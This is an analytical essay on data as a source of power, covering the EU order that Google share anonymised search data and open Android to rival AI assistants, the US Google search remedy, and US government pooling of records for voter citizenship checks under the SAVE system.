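It is hard to predict from search whether more data will give an AI company a lasting lead. More than 38% of the searches on Bing are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year, and Google's additional data would help most with rare terms like these. Tasks for an AI agent may be rarer still, because hardly any two companies have the same accounts or software. But Bing learns little about one search term from searches for another, while a language model can use what it learns from one task in many others. This makes each record more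 valuable to the company that has it, but it also lets a rival learn much of the same thing from different records.

### What an experiment would need to show

Existing studies cannot settle the question because companies with more users also tend to have more chips, better-paid researchers and wider distribution. A developer with many users could isolate the effect of behavioural data by training several copies of one model with the same methods, public text and computing power. One copy would learn from no records of behaviour, and the others from 1%, 10% and all of them. If the logarithmic curve holds, each tenfold increase in records would improve the model by the same amount, and the experiment would give a value of b for AI agents.

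The developer would also need to test substitutes for the records. It could give the copy without records more computing power, practice problems or answers distilled from another model, and measure how much of each it needed to catch up. If doubling the computing power made up for the missing records, a well-funded rival could overcome the advantage by spending more. If no reasonable amount did, the records would be a barrier to rivals.

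To find out whether the lead lasts, the researchers would have to continue the experiment for a year or more, with one copy receiving new records and another using only records from before the start. If Lei and colleagues had stopped after a few weeks, they would have overestimated the value of the leader's data by a factor of two. With AI agents, a short experiment could instead underestimate that value if users' work keeps changing.

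Better test results would still not show that a company could keep its customers, so the developer would have to give the different copies to randomly chosen customers, without telling them which they had, and offer each a rival's product on equal terms. Some customers would first use the rival's product for two weeks, as in the Bing experiment, so that the researchers could distinguish people who prefer the better-trained copy from people who have never tried anything else. Only a company that already has the users and their records can run such an experiment, and it would have little reason to publish the result if it found a large effect.

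## Does making a dominant firm share its data reduce its power?

A data-sharing mandate legally requires a dominant firm to give rivals access to some of its data. This comes close to testing how much the firm's data advantage is worth, which the firm has little reason to test itself. Google has been under such a mandate in the European Union since March 2024, under Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued a binding decision on how Google must comply, and sharing under the new rules should begin in January 2027. Until then, the main evidence on whether sharing reduces a dominant firm's power is the design of the new scheme and the failure of the old one.

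### Why the first scheme failed

Google opened its first scheme the day before the duty took effect. It offered rivals a quarterly file of about 30 billion rows containing the text of searches, the results people saw and the number of clicks. To protect privacy, Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It released figures for a result only if at least five had viewed it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (PPC Land, 2026), a trade publication's account of the Commission's reasoning, reports that these rules removed 90% to 100% of unique queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches.

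The two figures differ because most unique queries are rare. Suppose 60 of 100 searches are for "weather" and the other 40 are all different. Dropping those 40 removes 40% of the searches but about 98% of the unique queries (40 of 41). The only query left is "weather", which every search engine can already answer.

Desfontaines, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, explains why this made the file nearly useless. He is a privacy engineer who once led Google's anonymisation consulting team, and the Commission paid him to help design the new method. Rivals need Google's records for new or ambiguous queries whose best answers are on rarely visited websites, not for simple ones like "capital of switzerland". Of the queries Google receives each day, 15% are new.

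The data was also four and a half months old on average when it arrived, and included no location more precise than a country. A full quarter's file cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Google excluded AI chatbots, which it classed as virtual assistants rather than search engines. After more than two years, the scheme had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample.

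Rivals never received the data that might have mattered, so this failure is weak evidence about whether Google's power comes from data. It does show that a duty to share data may achieve nothing if the firm that must share it also chooses what form it takes.

### What rivals will receive

The new decision starts from the principle that Google must share the data it collects to improve its own search engine, except what anonymisation removes. *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's questions and answers on the decision, lists people's queries, their language and device type, the web addresses they saw, where each result appeared and what they did with it. A rival will be able to see, for example, that people clicked the first result, came straight back and then spent much longer on the second. Google does not have to share its algorithms, and the Commission has put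 off deciding how Google must share data from its chatbot, Gemini.

Before any of this leaves Google, the company must alter it in five steps:

1. Google removes usernames, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could link one person's searches.
2. Software splits each query into names, addresses, numbers and single words. Google deletes the query unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each part.
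3. Google deletes queries longer than 95% of those in the same language. In English the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
4. Google replaces the user's location with a large region and deletes records from groups that are too small.
5. Google links up to three searches again if the user was plainly refining one query, for instance by adding a word.

The second step keeps most of the rare queries. Perhaps only one person has ever searched for "bus from dundrum to red cow", an example from the Commission's reasoning, but many people have searched for each of the words. The old rule was based on how many people had typed the whole phrase, whereas the new one is based on how many have used its parts. PPC Land reports that the new rule removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries.

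The fourth step uses k-anonymity, which requires every combination of identifying details in a dataset to fit at least k people. Here the details are region, device type and language, and k is 1,000. Suppose 400 signed-in people in one Danish region search in Polish on tablets on the same day. Because the group is too small, Google replaces the region with "Denmark". If 1,500 people in the whole country match, their records stay in the file, but if only 800 do, Google deletes them. The Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

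Its April 2026 draft had set k at 50. The search company DuckDuckGo had already proposed 1,000, in slides that the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) published in February, so at least one likely recipient thought that useful data would remain at the higher number.

But k-anonymity does not cover the words of the query, which could still identify someone. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal analysis that broadly welcomes the decision, notes that a query made entirely of common words can still be unique in the world. The Commission relies on contracts to deal with the remaining risk. They require recipients to keep the data separate from their other data, delete it after 13 months, and not try to identify users. An independent auditor checks recipients before they receive any data, again within six months, and then every year.

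### The ban on training general-purpose AI

Recipients may use the data only to build and improve search. For an AI chatbot, this means grounding, the step that finds and ranks web pages before the language model writes an answer. A chatbot company may train a ranking model on Google's records, but not the general-purpose model that writes the answer. It also may not use the records for advertising or consumer profiling, or to copy Google's results systematically.

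The ban limits what the mandate can do about power in AI. The Commission wants to stop Google from turning its lead in search into a lead in chatbots, and better grounding could help, since a chatbot that finds the wrong pages gives wrong answers. But a rival can't use the records to train its main model on how people phrase requests or which answers satisfy them. The decision doesn't stop Google from doing this, although Article 5(2) may require it to ask users before combining their search data with data from a separate service. If records of behaviour turn out to improve general-purpose models, Google keeps that advantage.

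There are still good reasons for the ban. A language model can memorise parts of its training text, and a company cannot easily remove someone's searches from a finished model when the 13 months are over. Without the ban, a company with an already popular chatbot could also use Google's records to extend its lead.

Enforcement will be difficult because the auditors may look only at the separate environment and at the people who use the data or plan its use. They could miss a general-purpose model that is later trained on answers the improved search engine helped to produce, and it is unclear whether the ban covers such training.

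### How a young firm would apply

Imagine an AI search firm that its founders set up 18 months ago and launched in the EU eight months ago. It has raised €60 million and has had 90,000 EU users in every month since its launch. The criteria on Google's application page require a firm less than two years old to have more than €50 million in capital investment. It must also have had an average of 50,000 monthly EU users over the past year. If the four months before the launch count as zero, the firm's average is

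(8 × 90,000) / 12 = 60,000

so it qualifies.

With €40 million, the firm would not qualify for the data, even after it turns two. A firm older than that must have provided search services in the EU for two consecutive years, which this one will not have done until it is 34 months old. Even with €60 million, it would have to apply within the next six months, before it turns two, or wait another ten months. Wolters Kluwer objects that rules like these shut out technically excellent newcomers with little money. The Commission accepts that some real newcomers will not qualify, but hopes that firms that receive the data will sell these newcomers better search results.

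Google must respond to the firm's first approach within seven days. The firm can then get a free sample of 1,000 real rows, or pay for up to 10 million artificial queries. To see a 5% sample of the real data, it must first design a secure environment and pay for a report from an independent auditor. Until then, it has at most 1,000 real rows from which to judge whether the data is useful.

The price covers the extra cost of sharing, plus a return no higher than Google's cost of capital. Recipients split the common costs equally. If preparing the data cost €12 million, four recipients would pay €3 million each and twelve would pay €1 million each, whatever their size. If few firms wanted the data, each would pay more, which might discourage others. Under the old scheme, firms with less revenue paid less.

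Most owners of valuable technology want more licensees, because each one pays. At a low price, however, Google will earn little from a licence and may lose users to the firm that buys it, so Wolters Kluwer expects Google to have every reason to delay the data or make it less useful. The decision gives rivals no temporary access while they dispute the price with Google.

Once the firm has signed the licence and accepted the price, Google has ten days to open access. The firm receives each day's searches at least seven days late, for up to five years. The Commission says these limits will encourage recipients to develop their own technology. The experiment by Lei and colleagues gives this claim some support, since the company they studied improved most where it had collected more data of its own. But in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, only recent users lower a firm's costs. If the firm has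 not won enough users by the end of the fifth year, Google's advantage will return as soon as the data stops. The Commission can extend the five-year limit if it proves too short.

### Who is likely to gain

Very large companies can apply as well. A firm with a market value of at least €75 billion may have to pay an extra margin, capped at the same percentage as the operating margin of Google's search business. That expense would be negligible for Microsoft, which already has the computers, engineers and lawyers that the scheme requires, while a small search engine may have to hire them. According to an analysis mentioned by PPC Land, earlier measures under the Digital Markets Act helped Bing and Firefox more than they helped European challengers.

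Small firms have more to gain from the data itself. On the learning curve that Allcott and colleagues estimated, matching Google's data would add only about 1.3 points to Bing's click-through rate. For a search engine with a thousandth of Google's data, the same curve gives

0.89 × ln(1,000) ≈ 6.1 points

This is a rough guide, because it assumes the firm receives all of Google's data and can use it as well as Microsoft could. The firm would then have a much better product, but few people would know about it. ChatGPT already had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in 2026, who would notice an improvement without trying a new product.

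Google would likely face two or three stronger rivals, most of them also very large. Users could leave Google more easily, so its market power would fall. But a handful of companies would still control what people find online, and some of them would have more data than before.

The mandate could also weaken Microsoft. Most small search engines buy at least some of their results from a larger company. In August 2025 Microsoft withdrew the service that supplied many of them with Bing's results, and its replacement cost 40% to 483% more. A search engine that can use Google's records to decide which pages to collect and how to rank them has less need to pay such prices.

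### Opening Android to rival assistants

On the same day, the Commission ordered Google to open Android, its mobile operating system, to rival AI assistants. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. This decision concerns interoperability, the ability of a rival's product to work with a platform's features on equal terms.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on Android lists 11 features. Users will be able to call a rival assistant by voice while the phone is locked, or by holding down the home button. With the user's permission, the assistant will be able to read the screen, send a message through another app or order a meal in a window the user doesn't see. Google reserves many of these abilities for Gemini. Rivals will also be able to run in the background on the same terms as Google's own apps. Apple refused this kind of access to governments'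 Covid-19 apps.

| | Search data | Android features |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals get | An altered copy of past searches | Use of 11 features on a working phone |
| Who must agree | The searchers have no say | The phone's user |
| Price | Extra cost plus a limited return | Free |
| Timing | At least seven days late | New functions at the same time as Google |
| Deadline | January 2027 | August 2027, and August 2028 for several assistants that respond to voice at once |

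The first decision makes Google share data with its rivals but leaves Google in control of its search engine and the settings that bring people to it. The second lets Google keep its data but takes away its power to decide which assistants can work properly on Android. The two overlap somewhat, because the Android decision also gives assistants access to data, such as a flight number in someone's email. But assistants get this data from one person at a time, with that person's consent, and only because the rule limits what Google can block.

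For an AI assistant, the Android decision seems likely to matter more. A rival with excellent search results would still lose users if it could not hear them or open their apps. When people use a rival's assistant, the rival can also keep records of their behaviour. But phone makers can still sell the default position, so Gemini may still be the assistant people find on a new phone. Google may also set security standards for five of the most sensitive features, although independent bodies will help decide which assistants meet them.

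### Google's privacy objection

On the day of the decisions, Google published a statement, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, objecting that unfamiliar companies would receive Europeans' private searches without adequate anonymisation and without users' knowledge or consent. Google also warned of risks to trade secrets and national security. The company had earlier told journalists that its security team needed less than two hours to link searches, including some about pregnancy, to named people under the April draft.

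The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, with none of the contracts and security controls that would bind a recipient. It would consider the risk too high if an attacker could probably do any of three things:

- choose a person and find some of that person's searches
- choose a search at random and find out who made it
- identify large numbers of people by fairly simple methods.

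In the Commission's view, Google had shown none of these, because its examples were carefully chosen extreme cases.

The Commission's experts used a language model to guess which searches came from the same person, then examined the five most sensitive groups among 30,000 candidates. Many of the groups the model proposed were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. In another test, the chance of correctly linking searches on similar topics in a group of 1,000 was as low as 10%. Google found that the experts' report gave a 20% success rate for very similar searches in a group of 5,000, when the true figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error.

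These tests measure different risks. The Commission's suggest that an attacker would rarely identify a typical user, while Google's suggest that a determined attacker could identify some unusual ones. A low average risk is little reassurance to someone whose search about an illness is one of the unusual cases.

Both sides also have interests at stake. The privacy argument protects Google's lead, and Google admitted to the Commission that it had paid several respondents to the public consultation. Desfontaines defends a method that the Commission paid him to help design. But others criticised the April draft too. Olejnik's *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk* supported the aim of more competition but objected to an automatic stream of individual searches to companies that users know nothing about. The final version dropped the automatic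 connection and the exact times, and used much larger groups.

The changes do not give searchers a choice. The Commission holds that the law requires it to anonymise searchers and that doing so protects them. It does not require the same for people named in searches. If someone searches for a footballer or a local doctor, the name can stay in the data, and the recipient must handle it under the GDPR.

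Google appealed against both decisions on 29 September 2026. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said "People use Search for their most personal questions" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the search-data decision until the case is over, according to The News International's 2026 article *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*. There was no sign of a ruling on the suspension by early December. If the court suspends the decision, rivals may have to wait years for the data.

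### The American search case

An American court has also ordered Google to share data. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. His remedy, issued on 2 September 2025, requires Google to give qualified competitors data from its index of web pages and records of how users interact with results, but not advertising data, for six years, PPC Land reports. The competitors pay only the marginal cost of providing the data.

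The judge refused the strongest measures sought by the Justice Department and a group of states. Google did not have to sell its Chrome browser, and it may continue to pay Apple and others to make its search engine the default. He also declined to require a screen where people choose a search engine. But he prohibited exclusive contracts, and a further judgment in December 2025 limited default agreements to one year. He held back partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with Google.

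The American remedy combines data sharing with a modest limit on distribution. Rivals may now bid for default positions every year, so data and distribution could support each other. A search engine with better results has more to offer a phone maker. But Google earns more from each search than its rivals do, so it can usually outbid them. If the model by Allcott and colleagues is correct and sharing data would barely change Google's market share, the court chose a weak remedy and left Google with most of its control over the default, where a remedy would have been more powerful.

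Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and states cross-appealed. The appeals court could cancel the data-sharing order or send the case back for tougher remedies. It had not ruled by 5 December 2026. Oral argument was requested for as early as 9 December, so a decision is unlikely before 2027.

### What results would settle the question

The Commission has to evaluate its search-data measures by July 2028. The first figure to look at is how many firms have bought the full dataset, and how many of them are small. If there are still only one or two buyers, the price, the audits or the eligibility rules may be the reason, and the theory that data gives Google its power will remain untested.

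If many firms take part, the next step is to measure whether the data improves their search results. Recipients could use Google's data for a random half of their rare queries and compare how often people click the first result in each half. A higher rate with Google's data would show that its records contain something rivals could not get elsewhere.

Market shares are a better guide to whether Google has lost power, although the effects of the two European decisions will be hard to separate on phones once the Android changes arrive in August 2027. Desktop computers are a cleaner test because the Android decision doesn't affect them. If the firms that bought the data gain several percentage points of desktop search in the EU by 2029, while search engines that didn't buy it gain nothing, that would be strong evidence that data was an important source of Google's power. It would also contradict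 the prediction of a very small effect. If the buyers' search results improve but their market shares stay the same, default settings and habit are the more likely explanation for Google's position.

A small drop in Google's share could still matter a great deal to its rivals. Google has about 90% of searches, so if it lost one percentage point, its rivals' combined traffic would rise by a tenth. But if that gain went entirely to Microsoft and OpenAI, it would give little reason to hope that users will have a wider choice.

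Google could also lose power without losing market share, if the threat of losing users made it treat them, or the websites that depend on it, better. An effect on Microsoft might appear sooner, in the terms on which it syndicates its search results. If small search engines with access to Google's records began to get lower prices from Microsoft, the data would have given them some bargaining power even before it brought them any users.

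## Does pooling government records concentrate state power?

Data-sharing mandates try to spread a company's records among its rivals, but since 2025 the US government has made it easier to combine records held by separate agencies. Whether pooling these records adds to state power depends on what officials can do to people with combined records that they could not do with separate ones.

### Why Congress wanted separate records

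In the 1960s, officials and academics proposed a national data centre that would combine different agencies' records on each person, probably under Social Security numbers. A public outcry ended the plan. Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, partly in response to the proposal. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), an article for the digital rights group EFF, says Congress was also reacting to abuses of the McCarthy and Watergate eras, such as lists of political enemies.

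The Act turns agencies' files into data silos, stores of records that law or technical design keeps apart from others. An agency may not disclose a person's record to another agency without written consent, unless an exception applies. The exception for "routine use" is a form of purpose limitation, since the use must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that changes a system of records must publish a notice and give the public at least 30 days to comment on any new use. People can see their own records and ask for corrections. Since 1988, agencies have also needed a written agreement to match their databases by computer.

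Suppose an official wants a list of protesters who receive disability benefits. With one combined database, the official can run a search that perhaps nobody else will notice. With separate records, the official has to ask the benefits agency, whose staff may demand a legal reason, keep the written request or refuse. Keeping records separate doesn't make the abuse impossible, but it makes it slower and more visible because more people have to agree to it and more people know about it.

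### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directs agency heads, as far as the law allows, to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to let agencies share and consolidate those records. It also calls for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data that outside companies store.

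The government justifies pooling records by saying that separate databases duplicate work and hide fraud and overpayments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. If agencies never compare records, someone can claim the same benefit in two states or collect a dead relative's pension. The Treasury reported in January 2025 that five months of access to the Social Security Administration's full death records had helped it prevent or recover $31 million in improper payments.

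The Treasury's result is evidence for sharing records, but not necessarily for the order. Congress had authorised that access in 2020, and stopping payments to dead people requires little more than a name, an identifying number and a date of death. An agency can often find fraud by asking another agency one narrow question, without receiving its files.

Schwartz and Trujillo describe three waves of data consolidation under the Trump administration. The consolidation began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's cost-cutting team, continued with agencies sharing data with the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and then extended to state voter rolls. A lawsuit over the voter rolls has produced an unusually detailed account of what happened when the government linked two separate databases.

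### Three changes to a citizenship check

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress created it in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. On 25 March 2025, in a separate executive order about elections, President Trump told DHS to help states check the citizenship of voters, and the Social Security Administration to open its records for the purpose. DHS launched a new version of SAVE on 22 May. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) identifies three main changes:

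- The old system generally had no records of people who were citizens by birth. The new one covers them too.
- The old system searched mainly immigration records, using a number that DHS had given the person. The new one also searches Social Security records, using a full Social Security number or its last four digits.
- The old system handled one person at a time. The new one accepts a file listing many people.

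A state uploads names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from its voter roll. DHS passes them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each detail matches, whether its files list the person as a citizen and whether the person has died. If the state gave only four digits of someone's Social Security number, DHS receives all nine. The state then sees either confirmation that the voter is a citizen or a request for more information. This can take anywhere from seconds to days, according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

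The Social Security number makes searches of this size practical. Imagine 20,000 voters named Maria Garcia, with birth dates spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. The expected number of pairs who share both name and birth date is

(20,000 × 19,999) / (2 × 21,900) ≈ 9,100

If the last four digits of their numbers must also match, the expected number of such pairs falls to about one.

Bulk searches save a lot of labour. Texas's secretary of state announced in October 2025 that the state had checked more than 18 million voters and found 2,724 possible noncitizens. If each search took one minute, checking them individually would take one person about 150 years of full-time work. The old system would also have required immigration numbers that states do not have.

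### The ruling and the errors

The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for them and cancelled the new system on three legal grounds.

The Social Security Act makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential, and the judge held that SAVE disclosed both. She also found that the government had broken the Privacy Act, because people gave the information to get a Social Security number, not to have their right to vote checked. DHS and the Social Security Administration had published no notice before the launch. They published notices that autumn but put the modified system into effect without waiting for comments. Finally, she found a violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary decisions by agencies. In its own privacy reviews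 from July and September 2025, DHS had described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned of inaccurate data.

The main source of error is that immigrants often get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and nobody has to report the change to the Social Security Administration until the immigrant needs a new card or claims a benefit. The agency's records can therefore be good enough for paying pensions but wrong about who may vote.

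Four naturalised citizens in Texas gave sworn statements to the court after the state used SAVE to flag them as possible noncitizens and gave them 30 days to prove their citizenship. Two did so. Texas cancelled the voter registrations of the other two, who were still off the roll when they made their statements. An investigation in Travis County found that 25% of the people SAVE had flagged there had already proved their citizenship. The share who were citizens may be higher, since some citizens may never have had to provide proof.

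A search of everybody can produce mostly false alarms even when the error rate is low. Suppose a state has 10 million registered voters, 1,000 of whom are not citizens, and the records are wrong about one citizen in 2,000. The search flags the 1,000 noncitizens and about 5,000 citizens, so five out of six flags are mistaken. If officials searched only when they already had a reason to doubt someone's citizenship, a much smaller share of the flags would be mistaken.

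The government replied that few voters had outdated records and that those affected could correct them. Texas added that it never cancels a registration based on SAVE alone. Both points matter because contestability includes the chance to correct a mistake. But the person has to notice the letter, find the documents and answer within 30 days. One of the four learned of the problem only after the state had cancelled her registration.

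### The appeal and the later lawsuits

On 4 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against letting the government use the new SAVE during its appeal. The government had raised its main defence under the Social Security Act only after losing, and the majority was not persuaded that this defence would succeed. Three weeks later the Supreme Court restored the system for the duration of the appeal.

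In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court accepted that the plaintiffs could probably sue but held that their claims "likely lack merit". It relied on a 1996 immigration law that bars officials and agencies from restricting the sending of information about citizenship or immigration status to immigration authorities, "notwithstanding" any other law. The same law requires those authorities to answer states' questions about a person's status. The majority concluded that the law probably overrides the confidentiality rules.

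Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan. She argued that the 1996 law stops officials from imposing restrictions but leaves in place those that Congress wrote into other laws. Roll Call's *Supreme Court revives expansion of federal voter database* (2026) reports her view that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government. No ruling on the appeal itself was apparent by early December. If the majority's reading prevails, the law separating citizenship records from immigration authorities has had a large exception since 1996, and the records stayed apart for almost 30 years because nobody had linked them.

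The order came too late for states to use bulk searches to remove large numbers of voters before the November elections, because federal law forbids mass changes to voter rolls shortly before a vote. States could still look up individuals.

Other lawsuits concerned data the federal government wanted from states, or lists it wanted states to use. On 1 September EPIC challenged a plan to compile a "State Citizenship List" for every state under another executive order, from March 2026. *Challenging the Trump administration's threats to voting rights, privacy, and state authority* (Allen, 2026), a page by one of the groups representing EPIC, describes the plan as a federal attempt to control who can vote. By the end of the month EPIC was pressing for a quick decision, according to *EPIC Urges Federal Court to Rule Swiftly* (2026).

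The Justice Department had also been demanding states' unredacted voter rolls to compare them with immigration databases. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that a federal judge in Washington struck down this policy, holding that the voting laws the department relied on exist to protect the right to vote. News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026), published three weeks before the election, concluded that the effort had mostly failed.

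The department then sent California a list of 20,930 alleged noncitizens and demanded that officials separate their ballots. Analysts at the University of California, Los Angeles, working with an immigrant-rights group that had sued DHS in October, found that 8,880 of the names, or 42%, matched nobody on the state's current voter file and that at least 22 belonged to citizens. *Over 40% of names on DOJ list of alleged noncitizens* (Associated Press, 2026) reports these figures and notes that the federal prosecutor behind the demand called the analysis "bogus". The analysts were parties to a dispute, but Los Angeles County's election officials had also found the list "unreliable" (Parks and Joffe-Block, *Some on DOJ's 20,000 "likely" noncitizen list in Calif*, 2026).

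Several judges rejected the demand. On the eve of the election, Judge Tanya Chutkan ordered the government to stop sending such lists to more states, and to stop directing states that already had one to act on it. She found that the government had probably broken privacy and rulemaking laws, according to Knutson's *In victory for voters, judge orders Trump administration to stop challenging votes* (2026), published by a news site that a Democratic election lawyer founded. In *Judge blocks Trump administration scheme to disenfranchise voters*, EPIC, one of the plaintiffs, said government lawyers had admitted in court that the lists wrongly included many citizens.

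### What the data added

Linking the records made it possible to check a whole state's voters, but it did not give anyone authority to remove them.

| Step | What linked records added | What the state already had |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people to question | A check of the whole voter roll at once | The roll itself |
| Demanding proof of citizenship | A reason to write to a particular voter | Election staff and their legal authority |
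| Cancelling a registration | Nothing beyond the earlier flag | State law and officials willing to apply it |
| Prosecuting someone | A list of suspects | Criminal law, investigators and courts |

Texas and California show how much the last column matters. Texas officials had the authority to cancel registrations and chose to act on SAVE's results, so some citizens lost their registration. In California, state and local officials objected to the federal list, and judges sided with them. The Justice Department had the names but couldn't count or set aside ballots itself. It could still issue subpoenas and threaten officials with prosecution, and naturalised citizens who heard about the list may have been afraid to vote. The comparison is imperfect because the two lists were made differently and at different times.

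DHS's standard agreement for access to SAVE also requires states to contact a voter for proof of citizenship if the system returns any answer other than "U.S. citizen." This gave DHS some influence over how states treat voters, although it had no power to cancel registrations. The agreement could have pooled just as much data without imposing this duty.

An agency with plenty of staff and authority may still lack data. ICE has officers who can arrest people, but they need to know where to find them. In 2025 ICE asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000, according to court records in a case brought by the Center for Taxpayer Rights. Sharing an address used to send tax refunds directly adds to ICE's power, because it can help officers find someone they already had the authority to arrest.

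### Cheaper reading and bought data

The courts describe SAVE's automated check as a comparison of names, dates and numbers, which doesn't require AI. AI helps when records share no identifying number or consist of ordinary writing, speech or images. An agency can use it to judge whether two differently spelled names at the same address belong to one person, or to find every letter that mentions a particular protest.

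Suppose an agency has a million case files of 2,000 words each. An official who reads 250 words a minute would need about 133,000 hours to read them, or 67 years of full-time work. A language model would process them as about 2.7 billion tokens, costing $2,700 at $1 per million tokens. If it misread 1% of the files, 10,000 people could come under suspicion by mistake. Officials would need time to check those cases, so an agency that wants to avoid mistakes would save much less than one that doesn't care about them.

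Using AI to read government records weakens a protection that depended on the number of people involved, because fewer clerks see what an official is looking for and can object or tell a journalist. If AI also replaced the officials who carry out decisions, as in the scenarios for AI-enabled coups, it would remove another group of people who could refuse. The Privacy Act's limits on disclosure apply to records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. A model's search by description, for example for people who complained about a police raid, may not fit that definition until it produces their names.

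The government can also get around barriers between agencies' records by buying similar information from data brokers, which collect it from apps, shops, credit companies and public registers. The Delphi panellist imagined AI companies selling data to a government for surveillance, and brokers already do this kind of business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have nevertheless bought location data from brokers without a warrant, arguing that anyone can buy it.

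*American Dragnet* (2022), a report by Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, describes how ICE could find three in four American adults by buying access to utility records. When someone connected the electricity in a new home, ICE could learn the address without the tax authority disclosing anything. The Privacy Act would normally apply if ICE kept a copy of the records under people's names, but it might not if ICE only searched a broker's database.

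Data brokers can't replace every separate government database. They sell addresses and movements, but they have no complete register of citizenship and no copies of everyone's tax returns. Strict rules for agencies therefore still protect some of the most sensitive records, but people are still much easier to find than one would expect from the Privacy Act.

### Earlier evidence from China

Two studies of facial recognition in China, both from 2023 and based mainly on data from the 2010s, offer better evidence on cause and effect. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared AI companies that won contracts with Chinese police forces. Some forces had many surveillance cameras and could give a company a lot of video, while others had few. After winning a contract, companies working with the camera-rich forces developed significantly more commercial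 software than the rest. Both groups had gained a government customer, so the difference suggests that the data helped, though police forces with more cameras may also have been more demanding or better customers in other ways.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. The companies that supplied it went on to develop more products for both government and private customers.

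The results fit Harari's fear that data and AI could strengthen dictatorships, but they don't isolate the effect of pooling records. The police who used the cameras could already detain protesters, and people may have stayed at home because they expected arrest. If courts had released protesters, the same cameras might have deterred fewer people. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to a country where judges can stop the government from using a list.

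### Whether a silo survives its owner

Legal barriers between agencies' records depend on someone refusing a request. The Social Security Administration and DHS are separate agencies, but both answer to the president. The new SAVE launched 58 days after the elections order and a week after the two agencies signed their agreement. The court's ruling came 13 months later, and the Supreme Court suspended it after about three months. The Privacy Act therefore did little to slow the change, but was more effective at exposing it. The lawsuit made the agencies' internal warnings public, though only after states had begun to act on the results.

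Legislators can also remove the legal barriers that keep one agency's records from another. During the Second World War, Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that the disclosure took about a week.

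Voter rolls were harder to obtain because states hold them, and state officials don't work for the president. Many refused the Justice Department's demands, and the department had to go to court. Records seem to stay separate longer when an independent body controls them than when one leader controls several databases. Technical design can also help. For example, if each person has a different number in each database, officials can't match records without a separate key. But if the same government holds the key, it can order its staff to use it. The surest protection is not to collect or keep the record, which also means giving up its legitimate uses.

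Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the Privacy Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a student on a visa has no rights under it, and it does little about searches of brokers' databases. Independent oversight would address the problem that all agencies have the same boss. DHS's privacy reviewers recognised that the new SAVE broke the Act, but the system stayed in use. In 1974 the Senate wanted a permanent privacy board, but Congress settled for a temporary commission that could only study the subject and make recommendations.

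If the law were expanded without stronger oversight, the same officials could overlook the new rules too. An overseer also needs the power to block a link between sets of records before it starts, and some protection against dismissal. In January 2025, President Trump removed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside agencies. Even a board whose members were protected from dismissal could not enforce a confidentiality rule that Congress had repealed or that the Supreme Court had held was overridden by a later law.

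To measure what pooling adds, researchers could ask a state to run its whole voter roll through SAVE and investigate every flag before contacting anyone. They would count how many flagged people were ineligible, and how many of those the state's ordinary checks had already found. The government's argument for pooling would be much stronger if SAVE found many new cases with few mistakes. If most of the flagged people were citizens, pooling would mainly have given officials a reason to question people who had done nothing wrong.

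A fair test of whether keeping records apart limits state power would compare requests by different governments for records they were not supposed to have. Researchers would need to know who controlled the records in each case, how long the holder resisted, whether the public found out before anyone was harmed, and whether the government got the same information elsewhere. Successes are hard to study because an official who expects a refusal may never ask. But if independent holders rarely delayed a determined government for more than a few weeks, or if the government usually bought the data instead, keeping records apart would offer little protection against it.

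## Which checks work on data, which work on power, and where both are needed

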